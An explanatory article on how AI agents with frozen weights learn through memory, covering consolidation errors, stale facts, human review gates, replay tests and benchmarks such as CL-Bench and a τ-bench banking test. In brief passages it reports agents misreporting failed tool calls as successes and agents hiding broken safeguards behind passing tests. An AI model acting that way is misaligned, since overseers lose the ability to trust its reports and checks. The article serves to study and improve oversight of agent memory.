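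Neither long prompts nor poor instructions fully explains the drop in accuracy. Models do get worse as their context window fills, but padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. An automatic search for a better prompt raised accuracy with the damaged lessons from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the best prompt included an instruction to treat any stored strategy as "only a tentative hint", so it worked largely by making the model rely less on its memory.

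### Three ways to spoil a lesson

First, the model groups unlike episodes together. When it was free to keep whole episodes, its collection took 71 updates, or 568 examples, to cover all six puzzle families. An agent that must write general lessons after every 8 examples can't wait that long, and it routinely merged puzzles from different families into one lesson.

Second, a lesson can lose the conditions under which it applies, as when "freeze a stolen card first" becomes "always freeze the card first". In ALFWorld, the more lessons the agent distilled from tasks that involved moving an object, the worse it did on tasks that required cleaning the object before moving it. In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent that kept merging everything into one memory finished 203 points behind an agent that wrote fresh notes for each task. According to a model that rated the entries, the merged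 memory collected about five times as many overgeneral entries and about twenty times as many useless ones.

The third cause is overfitting to a narrow stream of tasks. When all the puzzles came from one family, the agent kept its score on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. The bank's agent could fail in the same way if every stolen card in a month belonged to a student and its lesson came to depend on student accounts.

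One bad entry can noticeably hurt an agent's performance. A WebShop memory contained a routine that led the agent to keep clicking through pages of search results when it should have bought something. Deleting the routine raised the success rate.

To find out which part of an update does the harm, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do with its existing lessons. These are GPT-5.4's scores after 400 updates, each based on a single new puzzle:

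| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Without any memory, the model scored 38.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting is the most damaging single step, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Banning rewrites raised the score by 7 points, and hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20. Earlier mistakes seem to do most of their harm by influencing how the model reads new material, much as the wrong note about the Pokémon Center led Claude to misread everything that happened afterwards. Hiding the old lessons isn't practical, though, because the model can't avoid duplicating lessons it can't see,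 and in a version with eight puzzles per update its memory outgrew the context window.

Some or all of the last gap in the table, from 70.0% to 76.6%, may come from the usefulness of code rather than from information lost in a first, undisturbed lesson. The original solutions were programs. When the agent kept solutions described in ordinary language instead, it scored 70.4%, about the same as with the best set of lessons.

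### How this differs from catastrophic forgetting

In these experiments, the model got worse at a fixed set of puzzles even though its weights never changed and the experiments added no new kind of task. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, which comes from training the weights on new tasks.

Mixing old material with new, the standard remedy for forgetting in neural networks, doesn't work for an agent's notes either. Mixing different tasks in one batch made the lessons worse, because the model merged things that didn't belong together. The agent's notes also fill up with confident statements that were never true, which is different from a network gradually losing an old ability.

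The two problems are similar in that a network, like the agent in these tests, usually does better when it learns from all the material at once than when it learns in sequence.

### ACE: small edits to a growing playbook

An earlier paper, *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes an extreme case of damage from rewriting. It tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which a model rewrites all its notes at every step, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model replaced them with a 122-token summary, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes. The paper calls this context collapse. It also describes a slower problem, brevity bias, in which repeated attempts to improve a prompt produce short, generic advice.

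Their own system, ACE, never asks a model to rewrite the whole text. It keeps a playbook of separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or misled the agent. The same language model plays three roles:

1. The generator attempts a task and marks the entries that were useful or misleading.
2. The reflector studies the attempt and its outcome, and extracts lessons.
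3. The curator turns those lessons into a few short entries.

An ordinary program then adds the new entries to the playbook and updates the counts. It can also compare the entries by meaning and remove near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the playbook gets too long.

The team came from Stanford, Berkeley and SambaNova, a company that sells AI computing systems. With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 56.1% as the agent worked, and to 59.5% when the agent first practised on training tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet reached 51.9%. ACE was also much cheaper because it writes only the changes. Labelling terms in financial reports cost $2.90 in tokens with ACE, compared with $17.70 with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

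On AppWorld, ACE learned from signals such as whether a program ran, without seeing correct answers. It did worse where such signals were missing. On the financial labelling task, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% with the correct answers but lowered it to 67.3% without them.

The later study by Zhang, Lin and colleagues was harder on ACE. It compared the system with a simpler memory that keeps a summary of each past attempt and never merges one attempt with another. These are the AppWorld results:

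| Model | No memory | Separate records of attempts | ACE, no correct answers | ACE, with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 73% | 65% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52% | 59% | 52% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 66% | 74% | 60% |

For two of the four models, one of ACE's two versions had the highest score, but ACE often did no better than an agent without memory. On ALFWorld, ACE helped, but less than the records did. Over four repetitions, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of the chores without memory, 75% with ACE and 91% with the records.

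ACE also deteriorated in a test of seven memory systems over 400 updates. Its AppWorld score with GPT-5.4-mini fell by 50 points from its peak, the largest fall of the seven, but with Claude Sonnet 5 it fell by only 10. According to the original paper, ACE needs a reasonably strong reflector, so weak models could explain part of the poor result. Small edits prevent the whole playbook from being lost at once, but whichever model is used, each entry is still a generalisation that may be wrong, and the model sees that entry when it next reflects.

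### Facts lost along the way

The bank's agent may also need to remember plain facts, such as the daily limit on a particular customer's card. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, present AgingBench, a benchmark that plants facts in simulated work lasting 50 to 200 sessions and asks about them at intervals. The team, from the University of Texas at Austin, distinguishes four ways in which an agent ages:

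- Details disappear as the agent writes and rewrites its memory.
- Similar entries crowd out the right one.
- The agent fails to keep up with facts that change.
- Maintenance, such as a switch to a new model, destroys something that the agent knew.

The first is hard to notice because an agent can keep giving fluent, well-formed answers after the value it needs has disappeared from its memory.

To locate a failure, Zhu and colleagues ask the agent the same question under three conditions. The agent first uses its own memory as usual. Next, it gets a perfect search over that memory, and if this fixes the answer, the ordinary search caused the failure. Finally, it gets the original passages. If only these fix the answer, the agent lost the fact when it wrote its notes. If the answer is still wrong, the model failed to use the passages.

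Replacing the model that maintained a memory sometimes made the memory lose facts it had previously kept, while systems that mainly store and search text were almost unaffected. Agents also increasingly failed to work out things like how often a value had changed, even with the full history in their context window.

Facts can also disappear within a single task. *AMBER* (2026) examined web agents that overwrite their working notes at every step. When a website rejected an action, the rejection remained in the notes after two steps in only 25.6% of runs, and after five steps in 0.8%. These agents repeated the rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their notes.

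### When the facts change

Never rewriting notes also carries a risk, because the agent keeps using old notes after the facts change. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the changed-facts test that Bronsdon cited. The agent had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, and the right tool changed partway through without any announcement. An agent that only added notes did well until the change, but it scored 0.21, against 0.31 without memory, in the phase when the old lessons were all wrong.

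Memory does harm in such a phase when

ξη > b

Here ξ (xi) is the probability that the search returns an outdated note, η is the probability that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit from notes that are still correct. Suppose the bank changes its card software. If the search returns an old procedure 60% of the time and the agent follows it 80% of those times, old procedures cause errors in 48% of cases. If the remaining notes prevent errors in 30% of cases, the agent would make fewer errors without its memory.

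Giving priority to the newest note didn't help, because the agent stored only its successes. After the change, its newest note still recorded an old success until it happened to try the right tool. In a separate test where the agent read each new fact directly, giving priority to the newest note scored 0.89, compared with 0.58 for an agent that kept all notes active.

Zhou and colleagues propose TEPA, a system that labels each note by subject. When recent results contradict a note, TEPA moves it to an archive that ordinary searches don't cover but people can still inspect. It scored 0.95 in the phase where the others failed. However, the experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the subject labels were correct by design. The scores show how the problem can arise, but they don't predict how often a real agent would have it.

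*When Memory Lies* (2026) found the same danger with real models. GPT-4o had to cross a map with deadly holes. It succeeded in 14.4% of attempts when it trusted notes about an earlier state of the map, and in 28.8% when it had no notes. It also died more often with the notes, in 74.4% of attempts compared with 28.0%, because it followed them into holes.

Experience can also lead agents to stop checking a tool's results once it has worked for them, as *Experience Rot* (2026) found in tests of six models. After a silent change to the tool, these agents reported failures as successes, and where the documentation was incomplete they did worse than agents with no experience. Checking the result helped more reliably than version labels or links to the documentation, but it required extra model calls.

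Consolidation, which is meant to deal with outdated facts, can create new confusion. In one test described in *StaleBench* (2026), a memory system merged separate facts about a subject into one entry, such as a racing rider's whole list of teams and years. When a larger model did the merging, entries averaged 332 characters and 61% of answers were correct, compared with 59 characters and 83% for a smaller model. With the longer entries, only 3% of answers gave the outdated value, but 37% gave a different wrong value. When a list includes later years, the agent may pick a later value than the question calls for.

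### Remedies and their costs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend keeping the original episodes as evidence and making consolidation optional. When their agents had the choice, they saved many episodes and wrote few general lessons. With GPT-5.4, the episodes alone accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

But an agent can't keep reading all its old transcripts forever. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) argues that a memory can't be searched without consolidation. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), simply replaying old episodes works poorly over long periods because irrelevant ones fill the context window. Zhang and colleagues accept this point. The memories in their study stayed small enough for the agent to read in full before each task, which would be impossible for a support desk with thousands of calls a day. The bank can still store every transcript cheaply,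 but it needs shorter notes to guide the agent to the right one.

Consolidating less often is an easy improvement. GPT-5.4 finished at 43% when it had to update its lessons after every puzzle, and at 59% when it updated them after every 32 puzzles. Ni and colleagues similarly found that, for the larger model, a skill merged from many transcripts at once was somewhat better than one edited after each transcript. For the bank, consolidating less often would mean merging similar cases weekly instead of doing a rewrite after each call.

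Editing single entries instead of rewriting the whole text also helps, but deletions need care. *StaleBench* tested a method in which a model keeps, rewrites or deletes the stored facts nearest to each new one. The model deleted facts about other people that the new information didn't affect, and for 13% of the facts tested, the search results contained no version of the fact. An archive like TEPA's is safer because somebody can restore an entry that the agent removed by mistake.

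A merge can also record how many lessons support each guideline. The system in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* merged 290 lessons from 147 attempts into 191 guidelines and stored this count with each one. The counts must add up to 290, and a program copies over any lesson the model missed, unchanged. 144 of the guidelines came from a single lesson each. The bank's rare fraud case would survive such a merge with a count of one, but the agent wouldn't use it if the developer later told the agent to ignore guidelines with low counts.

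Other systems guard against particular causes. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for different families of tasks and promotes a rule to the shared playbook only when several families support it. The program-repair agent in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) adopts a revised skill only if it passes a comparison with the old one on separate test tasks. The comparison prevents most harmful updates as long as the test tasks resemble the real work.

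*Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes a second agent that checks each proposed note against the working environment before saving it. At the bank, this agent could look up whether a card was frozen but couldn't freeze one. On a benchmark for continual learning, these checks raised the pass rate from 39% to 73% and halved the cost of running the main agent, which no longer had to keep exploring the same systems. The checking agent also saw the grade for each task, which few workplaces could provide so quickly.

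### Does dreaming solve the problem?

Dreaming follows several of these recommendations. It works in batches, reads the transcripts along with the notes and leaves the old store intact. It corrected the note about the Pokémon Center by going back to the original record, which an agent that has only its own earlier summary can't do.

Anthropic's wiki experiment is also evidence that repeated revision doesn't have to make memory worse, since the wiki was far more useful after 128 editing sessions than after two. The agents could check the original documents throughout, which fits the advice to keep the evidence. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports another encouraging result, in which Opus 5.5 finished *Pokémon Red* with short notes that it kept updating. There is no matching run without notes, so the model's own ability may explain much of that success.

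The reported experiments don't repeat the test that exposed the problem. Such a test would run dozens of dreams in a row on the same agent's notes, measure performance on a fixed set of tasks after each one, and compare the results with those of an agent that kept its transcripts without consolidating them. The test is more important because each dream can read at most 100 sessions. By December, a dream over the bank's latest cases would still revise the lesson from March, but it would no longer read the March transcript unless a developer had chosen to include it.

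## How does an agent show people what it has learned, and who approves it?

A bad rewrite of the March lesson in December can affect every later card case unless somebody checks the new wording first. A review gate allows for that check by holding a proposed change to the memory until a person or a test accepts it. Claude Managed Agents has no such gate by default, so an agent can write to its memory store and the change reaches other sessions that share the store without anyone's approval.

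### Where the gate goes

The earliest point for human approval is when the agent is about to save a note. Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* (2025) describes how the company added this step to its coding agent. The agent used to save memories automatically, users could see them only by opening the raw file, and low-quality entries piled up. Now the summary after each turn shows a line such as "1 Pending Memory", which the user can click to approve, edit or discard the note. This works well for a programmer who still has the conversation in mind, but the bank's agent talks only to customers, who can't approve its notes.

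Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, can draft notes and skills from past sessions for the user to review. Google's *Auto Memory* documents this experimental feature, which is off by default. A background agent reads old transcripts and looks for recurring facts and procedures. It considers only sessions that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten user messages. By default it proposes nothing unless the evidence is strong, so many runs produce no drafts. The drafts wait in an inbox, where the user can read a new skill's whole SKILL.md file before making it available, or see line by line how an existing note would change. The background agent can't edit the active memory files.

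A dream produces a whole new store and leaves the old one intact, so a developer can compare the two before attaching the new one to any session. Memories are text files that the developer can export, so an ordinary comparison program will list the changed lines. That list may be hard to read if the dream has moved entries between files and reworded most of them. Anthropic also keeps the dream's transcript, which helps a reviewer see what the model had read before it wrote a puzzling sentence.

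### Warp's pull requests

Warp, a company that makes a terminal for programmers, reviews what its agents learn in the same way as it reviews code. One of these agents, Buzz, monitors more than a thousand mentions of the company on social media each week. Warp's *Agents Need Feedback Loops, Not Perfect Prompts* describes how it learns:

1. Buzz posts each mention in a Slack channel and recommends a reply, a like, a note or no action. If it recommends a reply, it drafts one, but a person writes the final version.
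2. Team members react with an emoji that shows what they actually did. They can add a comment.
3. Once a day, Buzz compares its recommendations with the team's actions and works out what its instructions were missing.
4. It opens a pull request, a proposed change to files that shows the old and new lines and waits for approval. The request includes the feedback that Buzz looked at and the principle it wants to change.
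5. A person reviews the request. If they merge it, the next run uses the new instructions.

Anthropic's *Teaching agents to learn from your team* (2026), a session at its Code with Claude conference, presented this approach of treating instructions as code. The event page for Warp's *Code with Claude* session lists the speaker as Petra Donka, Warp's head of developer experience.

At first, Buzz turned every correction into a narrow rule. When a team member said a reply sounded too much like marketing, Buzz banned any mention of pricing in the first sentence. Warp then wrote a separate skill for learning from feedback, which tells Buzz to look for the principle behind a correction. Here, the principle was to empathize with someone who is venting before trying to sell them anything.

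Warp uses the same loop for an agent that sorts bug reports and feature requests. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes a report that should have received the label "ready to spec", which tells contributors that they can start writing a specification. The agent left the label off, and a maintainer commented on what he had expected and why. A second, scheduled agent collected such comments and proposed a small edit so that the label would apply whenever a report describes a real problem, even if the interface design is still open.

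In the live demonstration (Anthropic's webinar *How Warp builds self improving agents on Claude*), this edit relied on three comments by one maintainer. The comments quoted there all asked for labels the agent had failed to apply, so they couldn't show when the new rule would apply a label wrongly. A careful reviewer would want at least one example of a report that should not get the label.

Warp's *Build a self-improving agent* asks reviewers to check whether a principle generalises correctly or is really a specific rule, whether the change affects only the project's own skill and not the shared one, and whether it improves the agent's reasoning or only patches one case. These checks mostly guard against lessons that are too narrow. But *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that broad, underspecified lessons did more harm than specific ones, both on similar-looking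 tasks where they didn't apply and on tasks the agent could already do. Warp can use broad principles for Buzz because a person writes every reply. The bank's agent freezes cards by itself, so its lessons need precise conditions.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Suppose the bank's agent proposes to merge its three entries on stolen cards:

| Change | Text |
|---|---|
| Remove (March) | If a customer reports a card stolen and it is still active, freeze it, confirm the new status, then order the replacement |
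| Remove (April) | Stolen card: freeze it first, or the system rejects the order |
| Remove (demonstration) | For a stolen card, open the customer's record, freeze the card and order a replacement |
| Add | Before ordering a replacement card, freeze the old one and confirm its new status |

A busy reviewer might well approve the new entry because it is short, clear and apparently backed by three lessons. A reviewer who opens the three sources will find that each describes a theft and none mentions cracked or expiring cards. The store also has a transcript in which the agent replaced a cracked card without freezing it. The reviewer can put the word "stolen" back before approving the merge.

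Real agents also overgeneralize in their notes. In one example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked for kindness after failing an exam. The agent recorded this as a general rule about empathy and later endorsed an incorrect solution. A filter for malicious content wouldn't have caught the note, because the request was harmless and the agent wrote the note itself.

To catch such errors, a reviewer needs the exact change, the session it came from, the evidence for it and the behaviour it should alter. *Dreams on Paper* (2026), the abstract of a QCon San Francisco talk, proposes attaching to each observation a "receipt" that records the session, turn and outcome behind it. In Tang and colleagues' system, every proposed lesson must include the conditions under which it applies, what the agent should do differently, the expected effect and a way to check it.

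The bank's reviewer would probably learn most from a list of last month's cases in which the new wording would have changed the agent's actions. If the list includes 200 customers with cracked cards, even a reviewer who has forgotten the March case will easily see the error.

An agent can lose the links to its sources when it merges its notes. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* reports that an early version of the IBM team's software copied only certain fields into a merged guideline and silently dropped the rest, including the number of lessons behind the guideline. A regression test now checks that these numbers add up.

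*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such links help when the agent does the checking. The system links each lesson to a summary of the original attempt and to the full transcript. The agent should open these when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another one or comes from a failed attempt. According to one lesson in the paper, a household task was finished once the object lay beside the lit lamp, but the transcript behind the lesson contradicted this.

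Of the tasks that agents could usually solve without memory, they failed 4.5% with the links and 6.5% with the same lessons but no links. An agent with no memory failed 9.7% of those tasks on a rerun, so many such failures happen by chance. Failures that a model attributed to wrong or misapplied lessons fell from 26 to 13, which is better evidence that the links work. A person with the same links might do better or worse than the agent, since people know more about the work but have less time to read transcripts.

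### Version history, rollback and read-only stores

If a reviewer misses an error, somebody has to be able to trace and undo it later. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that in Claude Managed Agents, every change to a memory saves its full text as a new version, which later edits don't overwrite. A field described in Anthropic's *Memory Versions* identifies who made the change. If it was an agent, the developer can open the transcript of the session.

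A text isn't always written in the session where the agent learned the lesson. After a dream merges the three card entries, the new entry's history presumably leads to the dream rather than to the calls in March and April, so the entry itself should list its sources.

| Tool | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Keeps earlier texts, including those of deleted memories | Versions may disappear after 30 days, except for recent versions of memories still in the store |
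| Rollback | The developer retrieves an old version and writes its text back into the store | There is no single restore command |
| Redaction | Removes text from an old version but keeps the record of who changed it and when | It doesn't work on the current version until somebody replaces or deletes it |
| Read-only store | Rejects anything the agent tries to write | It blocks useful notes too |

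The 30-day limit matters for rare cases. If the agent deletes its lesson about an unusual fraud and the next such fraud comes three months later, the old text may be gone unless the bank exported it. Redaction removes things like a customer's card number that ended up in a note. Rollback restores the text but doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime, so the bank would still have to unfreeze any cards the agent froze by mistake.

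A developer can require human approval by using two stores. The first holds approved lessons, which the agent can read but not change. The agent writes new notes to the second, and a person copies the good ones into the first. The bank would have to give each session a fresh second store, because otherwise the agent would read its unapproved notes the next day. When the person corrects an entry, the system can also check that it hasn't changed since they read it, so that they don't overwrite a newer change.

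### How well do people catch wrong lessons?

It's hard to find any study that measures how accurately people review an agent's memory. The companies above describe their approval steps, but they don't report how many wrong lessons reviewers caught or missed. The closest evidence is individual cases and findings about other kinds of judgement, and none of it gives an error rate.

IBM's team found a wrong lesson that a reviewer could easily have approved. The agent had to collect results that a program returns in pages, and it followed a guideline, based on many lessons, to "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned". A page that isn't full is normally the last one, but the agent assumed a limit of 20 items per page when the default was 5. It therefore took the first page for the last and stopped, failing a task that it had passed without memory.

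The team corrected the guideline by hand. The agent now sets the page limit itself and continues until it gets an empty page. It passed the task again, and its success rate on hard tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, a gain of about four tasks, which is within what the team treats as noise. A reviewer would have had to know the program's default setting to spot the error by reading. The large number of lessons behind the guideline would have misled them, because it measures how often the agent reached a conclusion, not whether the conclusion is true.

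Reviewers may also be too ready to accept an explanation once they know how a case ended. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites psychological research from 1975 and 1988 which found that people judge decisions by their outcomes, and that knowing an outcome makes it seem predictable. A reviewer who saw Claude catch its Magikarp right after changing the timing of its button presses might approve the timing rule. It is reasonable to guess that these findings apply to memory review, but the research wasn't about agents.

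Reviewers probably pay less attention as the number of proposals rises, though the only direct evidence from these systems is anecdotal. Zach Lloyd, Warp's founder, said in the webinar that people start to ignore agents that produce a lot of unhelpful output, but he was talking about comments on code, not proposed memories. Reviewers' time is also limited. IBM's agent wrote about two lessons per attempt. At that rate, a support desk with 1,000 calls a day would produce 2,000 notes a day, which would take more than 33 hours to read at one minute each.

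Buzz avoids this by combining a day's feedback into a single pull request. According to an unofficial jc-aiwiki summary of Donka's talk, based on a machine transcript, the review takes about 60 seconds because the change is only a few lines of English. In that time, a reviewer can judge the wording but can hardly open the cases behind it.

Review also delays learning. Lloyd's *How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills* runs the improving agent once a day, while Warp's longer guide suggests starting weekly. On a weekly schedule, the improving agent proposes a change an average of three and a half days after a correction. If the bank gets four theft reports a day and its agent mishandles half of them, it will mishandle seven more in that time.

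Review also takes time. Sechdeva reports in *Closing the Loop*, an article on Salesforce's engineering blog, that one contributor's new skill took three days to merge, after 12 comments on its structure and six on conventions. A small edit by an agent should need less discussion, but it can still wait in a queue. If an error is urgent, it would be better for the bank's supervisor to correct the entry directly.

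### Replaying old tasks

A test can replace human approval. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) lists several kinds of test, including running a skill's code in isolation, having a second model judge its description and formally proving that it obeys certain rules. For lessons written in ordinary language, the most useful test is probably a replay, in which the agent repeats old tasks with and without the new lesson.

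The choice of cases largely determines which problems a replay can reveal. The system in *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026) accepts a set of skills only if results on past cases stay the same or improve. To test a changed skill, it replays cases in which the agent used the old version, and to test a new skill, it replays the cases that led to the proposal. In the bank example, both groups would consist of thefts, so the merged lesson to freeze every card would pass.

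Tang and colleagues deliberately look for tasks on which a lesson might fail. For each task x, they calculate

Δ(x) = score on x with the lesson − score on x without it

By default, their system accepts a lesson if it meets three conditions:

- On eight new tasks where the lesson should help, the average Δ is at least 3 percentage points.
- It fails on no more than 5% of 16 counterexamples, which are tasks chosen to expose a rule that is too broad. A failure means that the score drops or the expected effect doesn't appear.
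- On 16 tasks that the agent already solves, the average loss is no more than 1 percentage point.

If a lesson helps but most of its failures are in one kind of case, the system narrows the lesson's condition once and tests it again. For the merged card entry, good counterexamples would include cracked and expiring cards. The agent would freeze them, the test would count this as a failure, and the system could restrict the lesson to stolen cards.

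In one run, the system accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on the intended tasks. On average, these failed on 22.8% of the counterexamples, compared with 1.3% for the accepted lessons. A gate that tested only whether a lesson helps would have let in almost as many of these risky lessons as good ones. When the researchers removed the counterexamples, the share of accepted lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Having a language model judge the proposals instead of running the tests lowered the average AppWorld score from 78.8% to 74.1%.

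Chance makes replays less reliable. When IBM's team ran the same agent twice with identical settings, about 32 of 168 tasks switched between pass and fail. At that rate, about three of 16 old tasks would change result even if the lesson did nothing. The remedy is to repeat each task, but testing one lesson on 40 tasks, three times with the lesson and three times without, takes 240 runs.

Some work has no usable test. Warp, for example, can't send several versions of a public reply to see which one people like best. Even when there is a test, the agent can pass it in the wrong way. *The Memory Trap* reports agents that hid broken safeguards behind passing tests.

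People and replays are therefore likely to miss different errors:

| Error in a proposed lesson | Person with the sources | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| It drops a condition, such as "stolen" | Can catch it by opening the original cases | Misses it unless the tasks include other kinds of card |
| It relies on a wrong technical detail, such as the page limit | Will often miss it | Catches it if a task depends on that detail |
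| It credits a lucky success | May accept it because the outcome was good | Can catch it with enough repeats |
| It works but breaks a policy, for instance by skipping an identity check | Can catch it if the change is explicit | Misses it if the test checks only the result |
| The bank has changed its procedure since | Can catch it if they know about the change | Misses it if the tasks still use the old procedure |

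Using both human review and replays makes sense where the work allows it. Reviewers for *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent skills, read each skill for errors and also ran agents with and without it. A bank could run the replays first, so that people read only the proposals that pass. At the acceptance rate Tang and colleagues report, people would read about a quarter of the proposals and have more time to open the original cases.

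Some wrong lessons will still get through, and others will become wrong later. GitHub's Copilot agent checks a stored memory against the code it refers to before applying it (GitHub, 2026). Tang and colleagues' system keeps counting a lesson's failures after accepting it and stops retrieving it once there are too many.

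## How much do agents with frozen weights improve on the job?

A lesson can pass every review and still make no difference to the agent's work. Suppose the invented bank's agent resolved 70% of its card cases in March and 80% in September. Its notes may have helped, but the bank may also have rewritten its handbook, moved to a newer model or received easier cases. A high success rate doesn't prove learning either. Lorica points out that an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without improving, because it works out the same solutions afresh each time.

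### What a fair test needs

The most important control is a no-memory baseline, in which the same agent does the same tasks but starts each one with an empty store. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference between the two scores the gain. For task t, with r as the score:

gₜ = rₜ(with memory) − rₜ(without memory)

A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To compare kinds of work with different scoring scales, they divide the average gain by the most the agent could have gained:

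normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without)

If the bank's agent resolves 70% of cases without its notes and 85% with them, its normalised gain is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5, which means the notes prevent half of its failures. The gain can also be negative. In the changed-facts test that Bronsdon cited, an agent with outdated notes did worse than one with none.

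Static retrieval, in which the agent searches the bank's handbook but never writes anything, is a useful second control. An agent with a memory reads extra text before it acts, and reading the handbook might have led it to freeze the card just as well as reading its own note did. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the improvement comes from experience.

The tasks used to measure improvement should be similar enough that the agent can apply what it learned from earlier ones, but not identical, because then it could just store the answer. Asawa and colleagues built their benchmark, CL-Bench, around hidden regularities that an agent can discover only by doing the work. In one series, the agent plays 120 hands of poker against an opponent with a fixed and flawed strategy. The regularity must also be something the model can't know from training, or a stronger model would look like a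 better learner.

Finally, the test has to measure how well the agent does its work. LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which developers often use to compare memory systems, measure recall by asking the system questions about a long history of conversations. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists four things that must happen before experience improves an agent: the information must survive in the store, the agent must access it, the agent must use it, and the result must get better. Recall tests mostly cover the first two.

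The bank's agent could answer "Why did the system reject the order on 3 March?" and still order the next replacement card before freezing the old one. It could also handle every theft correctly by following one short rule, yet be unable to say which customer called that day, because it had sensibly not stored the name.

### The banking test

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, come closest to testing the whole loop on office work. All three work for The Memory Company, which sells Spark, the memory system they tested. They have released their data, including the outcome of every attempt.

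The agent serves simulated customers of a bank in 97 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Another language model plays the customer, who has a hidden personality and goal. The agent knows none of the bank's rules in advance and has to find them with a keyword search over about 700 policy documents. A program then checks whether the bank's database ended up in the right state. Even with the necessary documents already in the context window, the best models in earlier tests succeeded only about 40% of the time.

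The agent attempts each task four times, and it finishes one round of all 97 before starting the next. The store is empty at the start, and learning works like this:

1. During the conversation, the agent can search both the policy documents and its memory. It can't save anything yet, which keeps confident mistakes out of the store.
2. When the conversation ends, the agent receives feedback. In one version of the test, this is a single bit: right or wrong. In the other, the agent also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure.
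3. The agent writes a rule in the form "when the customer does this, then do that". If it failed and has only the verdict, it may record what to avoid but may not guess at the right answer.
4. In the next round, the agent can find the rule if it chooses to search for it.

The baseline agent searches the same policy documents but keeps nothing between attempts, so it serves as both the no-memory and the static-retrieval control. The researchers tested Mistral Large, an open model that a company can run on its own computers, and Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 5:

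| Model | Feedback it learned from | Solved in round 1 | Solved in round 4 | Success rate, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None (baseline) | 6 of 97 | 7 | 6.4% |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 5 | 14 | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large | Corrections | 9 | 23 | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None (baseline) | 22 | 24 | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections | 26 | 48 | 39.7% |

For Mistral Large, verdicts raised the overall success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. These averages include the first round, when the agent had no lesson about its current task. By the fourth round, corrections had more than tripled the number of tasks Mistral Large solved and doubled the number for Sonnet 5.

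With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline had failed all four times, and with verdicts it solved five. A few of these successes must be luck, since three of the 22 came in the first round, before the agent had received any correction for those tasks. Each version ran only once, so the ratios could easily change in a second run. The gain from verdicts is the least certain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points.

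Mistral Large also lost some of what it had learned. By the fourth round, it had again failed eight of the 22 newly solved tasks. With corrections, it repeated a success in the next round 65% of the time, barely more than the 61% baseline without corrections, which reflects tasks it found easy anyway. Sonnet 5 repeated its successes 83% of the time with corrections and 70% without, a clearer sign that it retained its lessons.

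The agent could add a rule after each of 388 conversations, but the scores didn't show the steady decline that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found under repeated consolidation. This may be because the agent's instructions forbade it to weaken or contradict a rule that the feedback had confirmed.

### Did the agent learn, or look up the answer?

The same tasks repeat, so a stored correction can act as an answer key. In the correction version, the agent is instructed to copy the right actions word for word into its rule, and a program rejects the rule if a decisive value is missing. When the customer returns with the same goal in the next round, the agent only needs to find the rule and follow it.

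Tablan and colleagues reply that each conversation is new and that the agent never sees the customer's hidden goal, so it has to recognise from what the customer says that a rule applies. A lot of office work is like this, and a clerk who remembers how the last such case ended has learned something useful, though this is a narrower achievement than getting better at banking.

The first round gives the best evidence on whether lessons carry over to new tasks, because by the last tasks the agent's store held lessons from nearly all the others. If those lessons carried over, the agent should have done noticeably better than the baseline. It solved 9 tasks with Mistral Large, compared with the baseline's 6, and 26 with Sonnet 5, compared with 22. Differences this small could be chance. The researchers suggest that the tasks are too independent, since each depends on its own decisive rule. The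 test shows agents improving on situations they have met before but provides no evidence that they improve on new ones.

After three rounds, Mistral Large had received the solution to every task it had failed, yet it solved only 23 of 97 tasks in the fourth. Having the right rule in the store didn't ensure that the agent searched for it, recognised that it applied and completed all the steps.

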